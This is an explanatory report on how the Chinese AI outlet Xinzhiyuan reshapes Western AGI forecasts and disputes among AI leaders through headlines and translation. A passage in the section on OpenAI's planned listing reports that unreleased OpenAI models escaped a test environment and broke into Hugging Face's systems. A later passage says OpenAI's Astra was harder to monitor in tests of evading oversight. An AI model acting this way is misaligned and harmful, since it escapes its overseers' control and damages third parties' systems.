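# How Xinzhiyuan (AI Era) reports AGI timelines and the disputes among AI leaders

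## What is Xinzhiyuan, and how does it make a story about AGI?

Xinzhiyuan (新智元), or AI Era in English, is a Chinese news outlet that covers artificial intelligence. It dates from 2015 and publishes mainly on WeChat, Tencent's messaging app. It mostly retells stories that first appeared in the West. Many of these are about disputes among the leaders of American AI laboratories over how soon machines will match human beings, whether today's methods can get there, and how dangerous the result would be. Xinzhiyuan's editors choose and translate the stories, usually adding a new introduction.

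A few terms come up in nearly all of this coverage. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI (通用人工智能), means AI that matches people across most mental work, though speakers define it differently and often don't say which definition they mean. Superintelligence, or ASI, means AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of that work. A timeline is a forecast of when one or the other will arrive. The systems behind ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, or LLMs (大语言模型), which learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People who expect LLMs to lead to AGI rely heavily on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve predictably with more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each further cut of a given percentage in a model's prediction error requires multiplying the computing power again, so adding the same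 amount as last time isn't enough.

The border between AGI and superintelligence is blurry in Chinese, as in English. *从 AGI 到 ASI* (2026) ("From AGI to ASI"), a discussion note from ShanghaiTech University that reviews work by Google DeepMind, describes AGI as AI that reaches or even surpasses the human level, a definition that overlaps with superintelligence. The note also treats any timeline as highly uncertain, which is hard to fit into a headline. Growing computing power and better algorithms speed progress, while a shortage of data, limits on energy and trouble with abstract thinking slow it. The note describes a long run of advances, driven by AI systems themselves, as more likely than one sudden "intelligence explosion".

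### Origins and standing

Yang Jing (杨静) founded Xinzhiyuan while working as a researcher at the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, a body affiliated with the Ministry of Civil Affairs, according to *The WeChat AI Field Guide*. The guide, which the English-language newsletter ChinaTalk compiles with help from its readers, counts the outlet among the earliest and most successful Chinese media start-ups to specialise in AI, but gives no revenue or subscriber numbers. WeChat has roughly 1.4 billion monthly users, according to CIW's *Tencent’s AI gamble runs through WeChat* (2026), but that figure represents Xinzhiyuan's potential readers rather than its actual ones.

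ChinaTalk also credits the outlet with hosting the first World AI Conference (WAIC) in 2016. The guide is misleading here, because anyone who follows Chinese AI policy will take that to mean the huge annual conference in Shanghai, which started in 2018 with government backing. Premier Li Qiang gave the keynote speech at the 2025 Shanghai conference and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with its headquarters in the city, as Geopolitechs (2025) reported from the first day. Xi Jinping has also headlined the conference, and his appearance prompted DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists. Xinzhiyuan's 2016 conference was a media company's event with the same name. It shows that the business went beyond publishing early on, but it isn't evidence of a link to the state.

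ChinaTalk describes Xinzhiyuan's feed as a mix of "repackaged stories from Western tech media", accessible explanations of new research, and material for enthusiasts. It finds little original reporting there but considers the outlet a solid single stop for keeping up with the field. It lists Xinzhiyuan under the heading "For headlines", together with QbitAI (量子位), a rival with similarly accessible coverage, and Synced (机器之心), which also dates from 2015 and follows machine-learning research. For original reporting, ChinaTalk recommends LatePost (晚点), which has interviews with founders and inside accounts of companies; GeekPark (极客公园), which publishes long articles; and 36Kr (36氪), which covers technology as a business.

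ChinaTalk's recommendation is only a few sentences long and isn't based on a count of articles. It suggests two articles to start with. In one, Xinzhiyuan's staff try out GPT-5-Codex, an OpenAI programming model, and the other explains the *Nature* paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. Neither retells a news story, so the charge of repackaging fits some of Xinzhiyuan's output much better than the rest. It fits best where most of the AGI forecasts and disputes appear, because those articles usually repeat what Sam Altman of OpenAI or Dario Amodei of Anthropic has already said elsewhere.

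ChinaTalk's guide doesn't criticize the outlet's accuracy or headlines, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the guide is a list of favourites. It does describe one popular AI influencer's posts as partly bait for excited clicks, though a different contributor wrote that entry.

### From WeChat to everywhere else

Xinzhiyuan publishes mainly through an official account, a publishing channel inside WeChat. ChinaTalk compares the system to Substack, the American newsletter platform. Anybody can open an account, and its articles go to subscribers' feeds. Ministries, newspapers, companies and public services all run them, and WeChat users read and forward the articles daily. Companies value followers enough that booths at the Shanghai conference offered cold water in the summer heat to visitors who scanned a WeChat code to follow the company, as Samm Sacks of the think tank New America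 recalls in DigiChina's collection.

Headlines matter to an account that depends on subscriptions and forwarding, because the headline is most of what people see before deciding whether to open or share an article. ChinaTalk notes that WeChat often restricts comments, which limits readers' ability to respond, and that it can be hard to find context beyond the article itself. A reader who suspects that a quotation leaves out the speaker's conditions would have to look up the foreign original, which may well be on a site that China's internet filters block.

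Xinzhiyuan's articles appear on WeChat and then on 36Kr, Sina Finance (the business section of the web portal Sina) and The Paper (a news site in Shanghai). Tencent's site for software developers carries some of the older ones. The same article can therefore appear under four or five outlets' names, and a reader who finds it on The Paper may well take it for The Paper's own reporting. The byline shows which outlet wrote it. 36Kr also runs articles by its own writers and by QbitAI, so a sensational headline there may not be Xinzhiyuan's.

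Republication can also change a text, although the best-described case involves 36Kr and not Xinzhiyuan. Zilan Qian wrote an article for ChinaTalk on why American companies build AI girlfriends and Chinese ones build AI boyfriends, then compared it with the Chinese version on 36Kr. The translators had replaced her opening, which compared the concerns of American and Chinese regulators, with their own introduction. They had cut the section linking Beijing's interest in AI boyfriends to falling birth rates, and a passage on a Chinese companion app as a possible security threat to the United States. They had also changed "inside the Great Firewall" to "inside the Great Wall". Qian guesses that some cuts were political and others were made for length, but she can't know, and this is only one article. Still, it shows that editors can change a Western text considerably through what they cut and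 what they put first, even if they leave the remaining sentences intact.

### The parts of an article

Xinzhiyuan nearly always opens a story with a label, and was already doing so in its second year. *【AI+机器学习半年志】2016上半年大事记(国际篇)* (2016), a short round-up of the first half of 2016, has a label in heavy square brackets followed by a restrained headline that amounts to "Major events, international part".

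The next paragraph opens with the outlet's name in the same brackets, 【新智元导读】. The last two characters mean something like "reader's guide", and the editors write this part in their own voice. They remark that the year is half over and ask whether readers remember AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go that March. They name their source, a technology blog called Turing Machine, and list what it covers, from hardware to books and people. They write that competition among the technology giants has truly reached white heat in 2016, and that whichever company finds a way to turn AI into products and income will have the head start.

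The body is the blogger's text in Chinese, and the blogger is less sure. The blogger writes that Google, Facebook, IBM and Apple have put billions of dollars into the field, and that machine learning looks like one of the few technologies in a generation that disrupt everything, but that it has barely begun compared with the web browser, email or the mobile phone. Even where the technology is good, nobody quite knows how to turn it into a product or make money from it. The blogger considers Google in some sense the only exception, and its method comes down to matching searches with advertisements and auctioning the space. Hearing how much IBM is spending on its Watson system, the blogger wonders whether anyone has yet seen light at the end of the tunnel, and whether that light is an oncoming train.

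The editors have not misreported anything, since the race and the question of money are both in the blog. But where the blogger doubts that many people know how to earn from this, the editors turn the doubt into an incentive by writing that whoever works it out will win. A reader who stops after the introduction learns that there is a race. Only the introduction makes clear that the "I" who wonders about IBM is a foreign blogger, so a reader who skips it could miss this.

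One early round-up can't establish how the outlet treats AGI forecasts ten years later, and the format has changed since. Paragraphs in newer articles are shorter, often a single sentence, which suits a phone screen. But a qualification that was originally in the same sentence as a prediction can end up two paragraphs below it or go missing. Articles now also end with a list of links to the foreign pages behind the story. These help anyone checking it, but when a long article lists several, it is not always obvious which sentence came from which page.

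### What translation does

Much of what Xinzhiyuan retells was first reported by others who had access to AI leaders. In August 2025, a week after the rocky launch of its GPT-5 model, OpenAI invited a small group of reporters to an on-the-record dinner with Altman in San Francisco. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, one guest's account, begins by disclosing that the writer's boyfriend works at Anthropic, a competitor. Another guest's report, Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), quotes his prediction that ChatGPT will say more words a day than all humans do, "at some point, if we stay on our growth rate".

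A Chinese writer who retells a dinner like this works from the published quotations. Altman's sentence has two hedges, and the translator has to keep both, even though Chinese would put the "if" clause first. The disclosure about the boyfriend is left out unless somebody thinks it worth including. If a second translator or software then turns the Chinese article into English, English readers get a translation of a translation of Altman's words, sometimes still inside quotation marks. Anyone who wants to quote him should go back to the dinner guests' original quotations.

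English readers mostly read Xinzhiyuan in machine translation, either on 36Kr's English pages or through WeChat's translation button, whose results ChinaTalk calls mediocre compared with ChatGPT's. Even the outlet's name gets mistranslated. Its last character, 元, can mean a beginning, as in the Chinese word for "era", but it is also the character for the currency unit, so AI Era becomes "New Intelligence Yuan".

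Altman's name causes more trouble in translation. The usual Chinese spelling of his surname, 奥特曼, is also the Chinese name of Ultraman, the Japanese television superhero, and translation software tends to translate it that way. An English reader who sees that Ultraman has raised money or made a forecast about superintelligence may reasonably conclude that the writer is making fun of Altman. Chinese readers know about the coincidence, and some joke about it, but the spelling alone doesn't signal mockery. Huanqiu's *OpenAI CEO山姆・奥特曼:预计2030年前通用人工智能将到来,未来AI或接管30%-40%工作*, a sober report on the website of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, uses it too. Fortune China, the Chinese edition of the American magazine *Fortune*, avoids the clash by adding a syllable, 奥尔特曼, in *山姆·奥尔特曼:AI将在2030年前超越人类智力* (2025). The tone of a Xinzhiyuan article is therefore better judged from the Chinese text.

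Those last two reports cover the same Altman interview, but they differ in more than his name. In Fortune China's version, Altman says he would be "very surprised" if there were no models by 2030 that could do things humans can't. In Huanqiu's, he would be "thoroughly puzzled". Huanqiu also introduces the remark as a definite prediction that AGI will arrive by then, and describes this AGI as a kind of "super AI" far beyond human intelligence. Fortune China has AI taking over 30 to 40 percent of the *tasks* in the economy, while Huanqiu writes 工作, which can mean either work or jobs. Neither report is sensational, and Huanqiu's prose is very dry. Forecasts can become more definite when reported in Chinese even without sensationalism, so not every such change in a Xinzhiyuan article comes from the outlet's taste for drama.

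## How does it report forecasts of when AGI will arrive?

Of those two Chinese reports, Fortune China's is closer to what Altman said. He told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Fortune (2025) quotes him. He didn't mention AGI in that sentence, and he went on to speak of tasks rather than jobs.

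Xinzhiyuan's articles on Altman need the same check, because he words his forecasts loosely and keeps changing what he is forecasting. Xinzhiyuan has also run opposing headlines about him, reporting on 14 August 2025 that he had changed his mind about AGI and on 30 August 2026 that he had four months to deliver it.

### Did Altman change his mind?

The August 2025 headline comes from an interview on CNBC's *Squawk Box* early that month. Asked whether GPT-5 brought the world any closer to AGI, Altman answered, "I think it's not a super useful term", according to the CNBC report that Newsio (2025) republished. He complained that the technology is moving so fast that the concept is getting harder to define. His objection to the term does not indicate whether he now expects AGI later than he used to.

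Another Chinese outlet, TMTPost, covered the same remark two days before Xinzhiyuan did. Its headline, *OpenAI CEO Says ‘AGI’ Term Losing Relevance* (Sun, 2025), prevents the misunderstanding by including the word "term". Sun also reported that Altman conceded GPT-5 could not yet learn continuously on its own, but still expected AI to make breakthroughs in mathematics and scientific discovery within two years.

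He had made this complaint before. PYMNTS (2025) reported that in January 2025 he told Bloomberg News that AGI had "become a very sloppy term" and that different people would apply it to each of the five levels OpenAI uses to measure its progress. According to AI Magazine (2025), he said in June, at a conference held by the data company Snowflake, that the question of what AGI is mostly doesn't matter and that even the same person will often define it differently. The magazine also reported him saying that whether people declared victory "in 2026 or 2028" mattered far less than progress continuing at the same steady rate.

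Xinzhiyuan's headline does have some support. In the same January, Altman had written that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Goldman (2025) read the episode in much the same way in an American business magazine. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift* contrasted the January statement with his August remark and treated the difference as a real change of mood across the industry. But Altman had called the term sloppy within days of claiming to know how to build AGI, which suggests that what changed by August was his emphasis. A reader who sees only that he has changed his mind about AGI will probably wrongly conclude that he has withdrawn a forecast.

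Altman was still avoiding the term "AGI" in October 2025, when he set a goal of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and said OpenAI would define what that meant rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* nevertheless has "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in its headline. PYMNTS had likewise headlined its report of the "sloppy term" interview with OpenAI's new model passing the "AGI threshold". Xinzhiyuan's habit of adding "AGI" where Altman avoids it is therefore hardly unique to Chinese media.

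### Where the 50 percent comes from

The other half of the August 2025 headline attributes to "MIT" a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. The number comes from *The road to artificial general intelligence*, an eight-page briefing paper by MIT Technology Review Insights. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology made no such forecast. Insights is the custom publishing division of *MIT Technology Review*, a magazine with ties to the university, and produces reports with commercial partners. Arm, which designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies, sponsored this one.

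Arm's interest is visible in parts of the paper. One of the four experts interviewed is an Arm vice president, the last page carries an advertisement for the company, and one of the main conclusions is that AGI will depend on a mix of processor types, which Arm designs. Insights states that it collected and reported the findings independently. Arm didn't invent the 50 percent figure, though, because the figure is older than the paper.

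The writers at Insights took the forecast from a survey they link to. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The respondents' combined forecasts gave each of several achievements at least a 50 percent chance by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch, writing a song that nobody could tell from a new one by a popular musician, and downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help. Grace and colleagues called these "milestones". The writers at Insights called them "AGI milestones", and Xinzhiyuan's headline mentions only AGI.

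If each milestone has a 50 percent chance of being reached, the chance of reaching them all is lower. For three independent milestones, it would be 12.5 percent. The true figure would be higher than that because the milestones are not independent, since a model that can achieve one will probably be good at the others. Even achieving every milestone on the list would not by itself show that a machine could do other tasks.

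Xinzhiyuan's article also reports the researchers' forecast for something much closer to what most people understand by AGI: machines outperforming people at every possible task. The researchers put the chance of this at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. This forecast depends on the hardest task, whereas each milestone is judged separately, so the three percentages don't contradict one another. But a reader who takes them all to be about AGI will think the article gives even odds of it arriving by 2028 and also by 2047.

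If the chance given in the survey rises evenly from 10 percent in 2027 to 50 percent in 2047, it is about 12 percent in 2028. The headline's figure is therefore about four times too high for readers who take AGI to mean a machine better than people at everything.

The survey's 2047 forecast assumed that science would continue without disruption, a condition the briefing paper leaves out. The answers were more cautious when Grace and colleagues asked about the full automation of all *occupations* instead of all tasks, and the date for a 50 percent chance moved to 2116. The two questions sound nearly the same, but the answers are almost seventy years apart, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either date. The survey was also nearly two years old when Xinzhiyuan's article came out, which is a long time in this field.

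*The Road to Artificial General Intelligence*, Semiconductor Engineering's promotional summary for chip engineers, takes a very different number from the same paper, listing a "50% chance of full AGI by 2047" among the main points. The nineteen-year difference comes entirely from which line the writer picked. "Full AGI" is also an interpretation, but a fairer one, since the 2047 figure at least covers every task.

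### What happens to Amodei's forecast

The same briefing paper reports a forecast by Dario Amodei, which had already become less cautious before any Chinese writer reported it. According to MIT Technology Review Insights, Amodei predicts that some form of "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026. It would have the knowledge of a Nobel Prize winner in its field, move between text, audio and the physical world, and work towards goals by itself instead of only answering questions.

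The paper links to Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where the sentence about 2026 adds that powerful AI could also take much longer. Insights kept "could" and "as early as" but dropped the rest. Amodei also writes that he prefers the term "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and too closely tied to science fiction, an objection similar to Altman's.

Semiconductor Engineering summarizes this as "Experts predict early AGI traits by 2026". The paper's only 2026 forecast is Amodei's, so the summary apparently attributes one executive's forecast to several experts. It also replaces his chosen term with "AGI", which he avoids. Because these changes are already in the English summary, a Chinese editor could translate it accurately and still give readers a forecast that Amodei didn't make.

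### Four months to deliver AGI

*奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* ("Altman's last battle! Four months from now, deliver AGI", 2026) ran under Xinzhiyuan's byline on the technology pages of the Phoenix news site, ifeng.com. It draws on the journalist Alex Heath's interviews for *TIME*, published on 26 August 2026 as *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, and on a recorded conversation of more than two hours.

Altman told *TIME* that he expects an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026). Xinzhiyuan reports this accurately, making clear that the system is internal and that the label depends on Altman's judgment. The editors write that by the end of the year there will be a system inside OpenAI that he is willing to call AGI.

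The headline has neither. Its verb, 交付, ordinarily means handing over goods or a finished project to a customer, but a system that stays inside OpenAI would not be delivered to anyone. The four-month figure is calculated correctly, but it presents an expectation as a deadline. The article also never defines AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and eWeek includes that definition just before the forecast. Without it, Xinzhiyuan's readers can't tell what Altman would have to show at the end of December.

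The editors follow the forecast with a single sentence on Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, whom they describe as relatively conservative. Chen thinks OpenAI is still 20 percent short of AGI. The editors don't explain what the 20 percent measures, and Chen gives no date. If the remaining 20 percent is the hardest part, it could take longer than everything before it. The remark is compatible with Altman's forecast and with a much later one, and it deserved more than a sentence.

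Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, gets more space. The article opens by saying that somebody has already announced the arrival of AGI, then quotes Huang as saying on Nvidia's 26 August earnings call that, for many tasks, we can say that we have achieved AGI. "For many tasks" weakens the claim considerably, since generality is what separates AGI from software that is good at some things. The section heading a few lines later omits this qualification: "老黄先喊了，AGI已经实现！" ("Old Huang shouted it first: AGI has already been achieved!"). Directly below it, the editors report Huang's view that there is little point in arguing about AGI, because the industry hasn't agreed on what intelligence is, let alone how to measure it. They do explain why the perfect test score he mentioned doesn't count as an official result.

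The article gives two versions of a second remark by Huang. It first reports him as saying that Nvidia may in future need only about 40,000 human employees, alongside 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones. Near the end, it quotes him as saying "40,000 people commanding 4 million AI agents", omitting "may" and the lower figure of 400,000.

### The reasons given for the date

Xinzhiyuan tries to explain why Altman might be right in a section headed with the question of what makes him dare to name the end of the year. Much of the explanation concerns Astra, the OpenAI model then about to be released. The editors write that Astra can take an idea for an experiment, write the code in OpenAI's own software, run the experiment and report the results. Given a research paper, it can do work that would take a top human researcher about a week. It also helped design OpenAI's first chip, where two central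 software components ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as versions written by human experts.

The editors add that an Nvidia system spent seven days improving low-level chip code without human help, trying more than 500 approaches and submitting 40 working versions. They conclude that AI is starting to build AI, and that Altman's forecast therefore has a basis. This is a serious argument and better than a bare date, but chip code is an unusually convenient task because a computer can immediately measure whether each new version runs faster. Much economically valuable work can't be scored so quickly, so this success is better evidence of faster AI research than of a system that meets the charter's definition.

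Xinzhiyuan also slightly overstates what Altman said. He told *TIME* that he expects Astra to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "very AGI-like". Xinzhiyuan translates this well, but then tells readers that the phrase means creating things that nobody in the world yet knows, and doing so out of thin air, which Altman did not say.

The editors also cite leaks as support. People who track unreleased models had reported that OpenAI finished the first stage of training another model, Bel, in August, and that it has more than 10 trillion parameters. The editors label this as leaked information and write only that Bel might become the basis of a model that crosses the AGI threshold. They hedge more carefully with this anonymous material than in the headline about a named man who spoke on the record.

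### A forecast as a stock market story

What turns Altman's expectation into a "last battle" is OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public. The introduction has him needing to play the AGI card before the company lists next year. Otherwise, when he rings the opening bell, a rival will already be standing in front of him that listed earlier, makes a profit and has twice the market value. The rival is Anthropic. Further down, Xinzhiyuan gives the estimates behind this, which it attributes to an unnamed institution:

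- Anthropic has an 88 percent chance of listing before OpenAI.
- The most likely dates are 26 October 2026 for Anthropic and 15 July 2027 for OpenAI.
- On their first day of trading, Anthropic would be worth 1.82 trillion dollars and OpenAI 1.06 trillion.

On those figures, Anthropic would be worth about 72 percent more than OpenAI, not twice as much. The introduction also presents next year's listing as more certain than it is. OpenAI's chief financial officer told staff that the company would list in 2027 or earlier if business kept improving, but the editors mention this condition only near the end.

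The rivalry is real. Altman admitted to *TIME* that OpenAI "fell behind where we wanted to be", and eWeek, citing the same interview, puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above 65 billion dollars and OpenAI's at roughly 40 billion. However, the link between AGI and the share sale is Xinzhiyuan's own. The editors call AGI by year-end the most "crucial" page of the prospectus, but they quote nobody at OpenAI who connects the two. The link is a reasonable guess about Altman's motives. The article uses it only to make the forecast seem more important, though it could equally be a reason to doubt him, since someone about to sell shares has good cause to predict success.

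Xinzhiyuan omits another part of the interview entirely. In July, unreleased OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then froze or slowed some of its research and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves through trial and reward. "Getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum," Altman said. Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, the page for Heath's recorded conversation, opens with this. Xinzhiyuan attributes the companies' delay in releasing finished models only to tactics, citing unnamed internet users who think that whoever releases first will be overtaken within days.

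Altman knew about the pause when he forecast the end of 2026, so he presumably allowed for it. But the pause is still the most concrete reason in the interview why the date might slip. A reader who knows only that OpenAI is in a race it cannot retreat from would hardly guess that the company had just slowed down on purpose.

### After the headline

Three days later, on 2 September, Altman told Axios (2026) that OpenAI had "much, much, much more capable models coming soon" and that the next generation would be "sobering for everybody". OpenAI released Astra that week with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the loss of monitorability serious.

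The slogan welcomes people to an era without stating that a particular model meets the company's definition of AGI. Anyone who had read Xinzhiyuan's headline could still take it to mean that Altman's forecast had come true almost four months early. The forecast runs to 31 December 2026, so in early December it has a few weeks left. Even then it will be hard to check, because the system he described may never be released, and OpenAI decides what to call it.

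| Speaker | Original claim | Headline | Article text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in the 2023 survey | At least 50% by 2028 for each of several milestones; 50% by 2047 for machines better at every task | "MIT" gives AGI 50% by 2028 | Also has 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047 for every task |
| Sam Altman, August 2026 | Expects an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI by the end of 2026 | Deliver AGI in four months | Keeps "inside OpenAI" and "willing to call" |
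| Mark Chen, as Xinzhiyuan reports him | OpenAI is 20% short of AGI | No mention | One sentence, with no explanation of the 20% |
| Jensen Huang, as Xinzhiyuan quotes him | AGI achieved "for many tasks" | Section heading: AGI has already been achieved | Quotes the remark with its qualification |

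## How does it report the dispute over whether larger language models lead to AGI?

Altman's forecast for the end of 2026 is plausible only if today's language models need little beyond more computing power and training to reach AGI. Yann LeCun (杨立昆), a Turing Award winner who has left Meta for his own venture, AMI Labs, is the best-known researcher who thinks they need more than that. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience there in April 2026 that "AI sucks" and that systems which manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart.

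Xinzhiyuan has covered the dispute between LeCun and his opponents mainly through scores on a test called ARC. In August 2025 it cited a score of 0 percent as evidence that language models might not be enough for AGI. A year later it reported a perfect score by a system built on a language model.

### LeCun's argument

LeCun thinks of intelligence as the ability to predict what an action will lead to and to plan with those predictions. His case against language models has three steps:

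1. A language model learns to predict text. Text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by moving around in the physical world, so the model never gets a reliable picture of how that world behaves.
2. Planning requires such a picture, which LeCun calls a world model (世界模型), because a planner has to compare what different actions would lead to before choosing one.
3. More text and larger models improve the prediction of text, which was not what was missing. Scaling language models will therefore not produce human-level intelligence.

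LeCun wants to replace large language models with systems that learn from the senses. In a February 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for machines that learn intuitive physics from video, have a consistent memory and can plan. Learning from video is not enough by itself. Fortune (2026) explains that some video models try to predict every pixel of the next frame, while LeCun's approach is to predict at a more abstract level, closer to objects and concepts. For example, anyone can predict that a glass falling off a table will break, even though the shape of every splinter is unpredictable.

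LeCun sometimes states the conclusion more broadly. Fortune reported that at Davos in January 2026 he ruled out reaching human-level intelligence by training LLMs or by "training on text only". The claim about text is easier to defend, but it matters less now that leading models also accept images.

### The case for scaling

Few people dispute that planning requires some idea of consequences, but they disagree about whether a language model can acquire one. Adam Brown of Google DeepMind argued in a debate with LeCun that predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) is a simple rule, but at massive scale it produces complexity that people perceive as understanding. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* summarizes his case. On this view, a model learns about the physical world because doing so helps it predict text. If somebody in a story knocks a glass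 off a table, a model that represents falling and breaking in some form will continue the story better than one that doesn't.

LeCun cites Moravec's paradox, in that computers mastered calculus decades ago but robots still can't do what any cat can. This is a good objection to the idea that language models will soon run a household, but a weaker one to AGI as OpenAI's charter defines it, because much economically valuable work is done on a computer.

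Besides training models to predict text, laboratories now use reinforcement learning to teach them to reason through problems before answering, and give them tools and memory. Some people call all of this scaling, while others use the word only for larger models and more data. The claim that scaling will be enough to reach AGI is much easier to believe under the broader definition, but it is also vaguer.

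Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist and a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, takes a position between the two sides. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the field needed fundamental research again instead of ever-larger models, and that models had to learn more efficiently, as people do. The Decoder (2025) reported this as a turning point, then added an update two days later with Sutskever's clarification on X that the current approach would keep bringing improvements and wouldn't stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. Readers who saw only the first version might have expected progress to slow down in 2026, which Sutskever wasn't predicting.

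### Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

In December 2025 LeCun said on another podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He was talking about people rather than language models. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialized and only seems general to us. His example is chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search enough possible moves. He had made the same point in Paris ten months earlier, when he called the term AGI "kind of a misnomer".

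Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. Hassabis conceded that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in what it is learning, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and today's AI models approximate versions of the Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that can carry out any computation. As for chess, he found it amazing that people had invented the game at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

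Both men can be right, because LeCun is talking about what a brain does well with the memory it has, and Hassabis about what it could learn without that limit. Hassabis's argument is less useful for predicting AI than it looks, since real systems run short of time, memory and data. The dispute also doesn't settle whether scaling will work, because someone could agree with LeCun that human intelligence is specialized and still expect language models to match it. At Davos a month later, Hassabis partly agreed with LeCun about the limits of current models, while Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took a different view there.

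The exchange is also awkward to translate into Chinese. Hassabis accuses LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, but 通用 can mean either "general", as in 通用人工智能 (AGI), or "universal", as in 通用图灵机 (universal Turing machine). Using 通用 for both would erase the distinction, so a translator needs a second word, such as 普适 for "universal", and probably a sentence of explanation.

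Signed Xinzhiyuan articles on these arguments are hard to find on the open web, and none turns up on LeCun's clash with Hassabis or on Sutskever's interview. This is weak evidence that Xinzhiyuan skipped both, because many WeChat articles never reach search engines and the outlet specializes in retelling Western disputes. Scaling does come up in the two articles about Altman, from August 2025 and August 2026, but both headlines are about Altman and the arrival of AGI, and the evidence on scaling is mostly ARC scores.

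### From 0 to 100 percent

ARC-AGI is a series of tests from ARC Prize, an organization that the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The third consists of small games with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to experiment to find out what the buttons do and what counts as winning.

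In August 2025 Xinzhiyuan reported that plain language models scored 0 percent on ARC, and argued from this that AI may need a new architecture. The score is from the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. On the first, GPT-4o had reached 5 percent in 2024. The score also covers only plain models, which answer in one go without extended reasoning. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes these from reasoning systems, which may be language models too.

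Eight months before Xinzhiyuan's article, there was already good reason to doubt the conclusion. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 had risen only from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o four years later. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a language model trained to reason at length, scored 87.5 percent in a configuration that used 172 times as much computing power as its cheaper run. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote (quoted in Willison 2024).

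So the 0 percent was decent evidence that enlarging models without letting them reason would not solve these puzzles. It was poor evidence that language models had to go. The scores that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives for Anthropic's model make this much clearer:

| Version | Task | Earlier score | Claude Opus 5, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Grid puzzles | 5% for GPT-4o (2024) | 97.5% |
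| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder grid puzzles | 0% for plain language models (2025) | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Games without instructions | 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 30.16% |

The last figure was the record on 24 July 2026. OpenAI released Astra several weeks later, so it has probably been overtaken.

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on the share of games won and on how many actions the player needed compared with people trying the game for the first time, so a model that wins with many unnecessary actions scores badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated tasks into algebraic notation during testing and came up with its own equations for reflections.

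A score of 30 percent on ARC-AGI-3 is awkward for LeCun. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he argued that real intelligence appears when someone solves a new problem without prior training, and that current language models therefore aren't intelligent. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing that ability. The score is well short of the human baseline but nearly four times the previous record.

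The perfect score in Xinzhiyuan's August 2026 article came from AVO, the same Nvidia system that had spent seven days improving chip code. AVO runs an unmodified Opus 5 but adds a memory of earlier attempts and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck. Xinzhiyuan gave the 30.16 percent as the model's score without these additions, so a reader could easily conclude that the additions more than tripled the score.

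Nvidia warns against that conclusion. Its run used a different reasoning setting and evaluation setup from ARC Prize's, so the gap doesn't measure what AVO contributed. The official run also gave the model some memory, since ARC Prize's own software either carries the model's notes forward or preserves its earlier reasoning. Another system using Opus 5, VISTA, also completed all 183 levels, in 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624. Nvidia's memory and supervisor were therefore not necessary for finishing the games, though they may have saved some moves. But the subtitle of Nvidia's post still has AVO taking Opus 5 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%", the comparison Nvidia warns about in the text.

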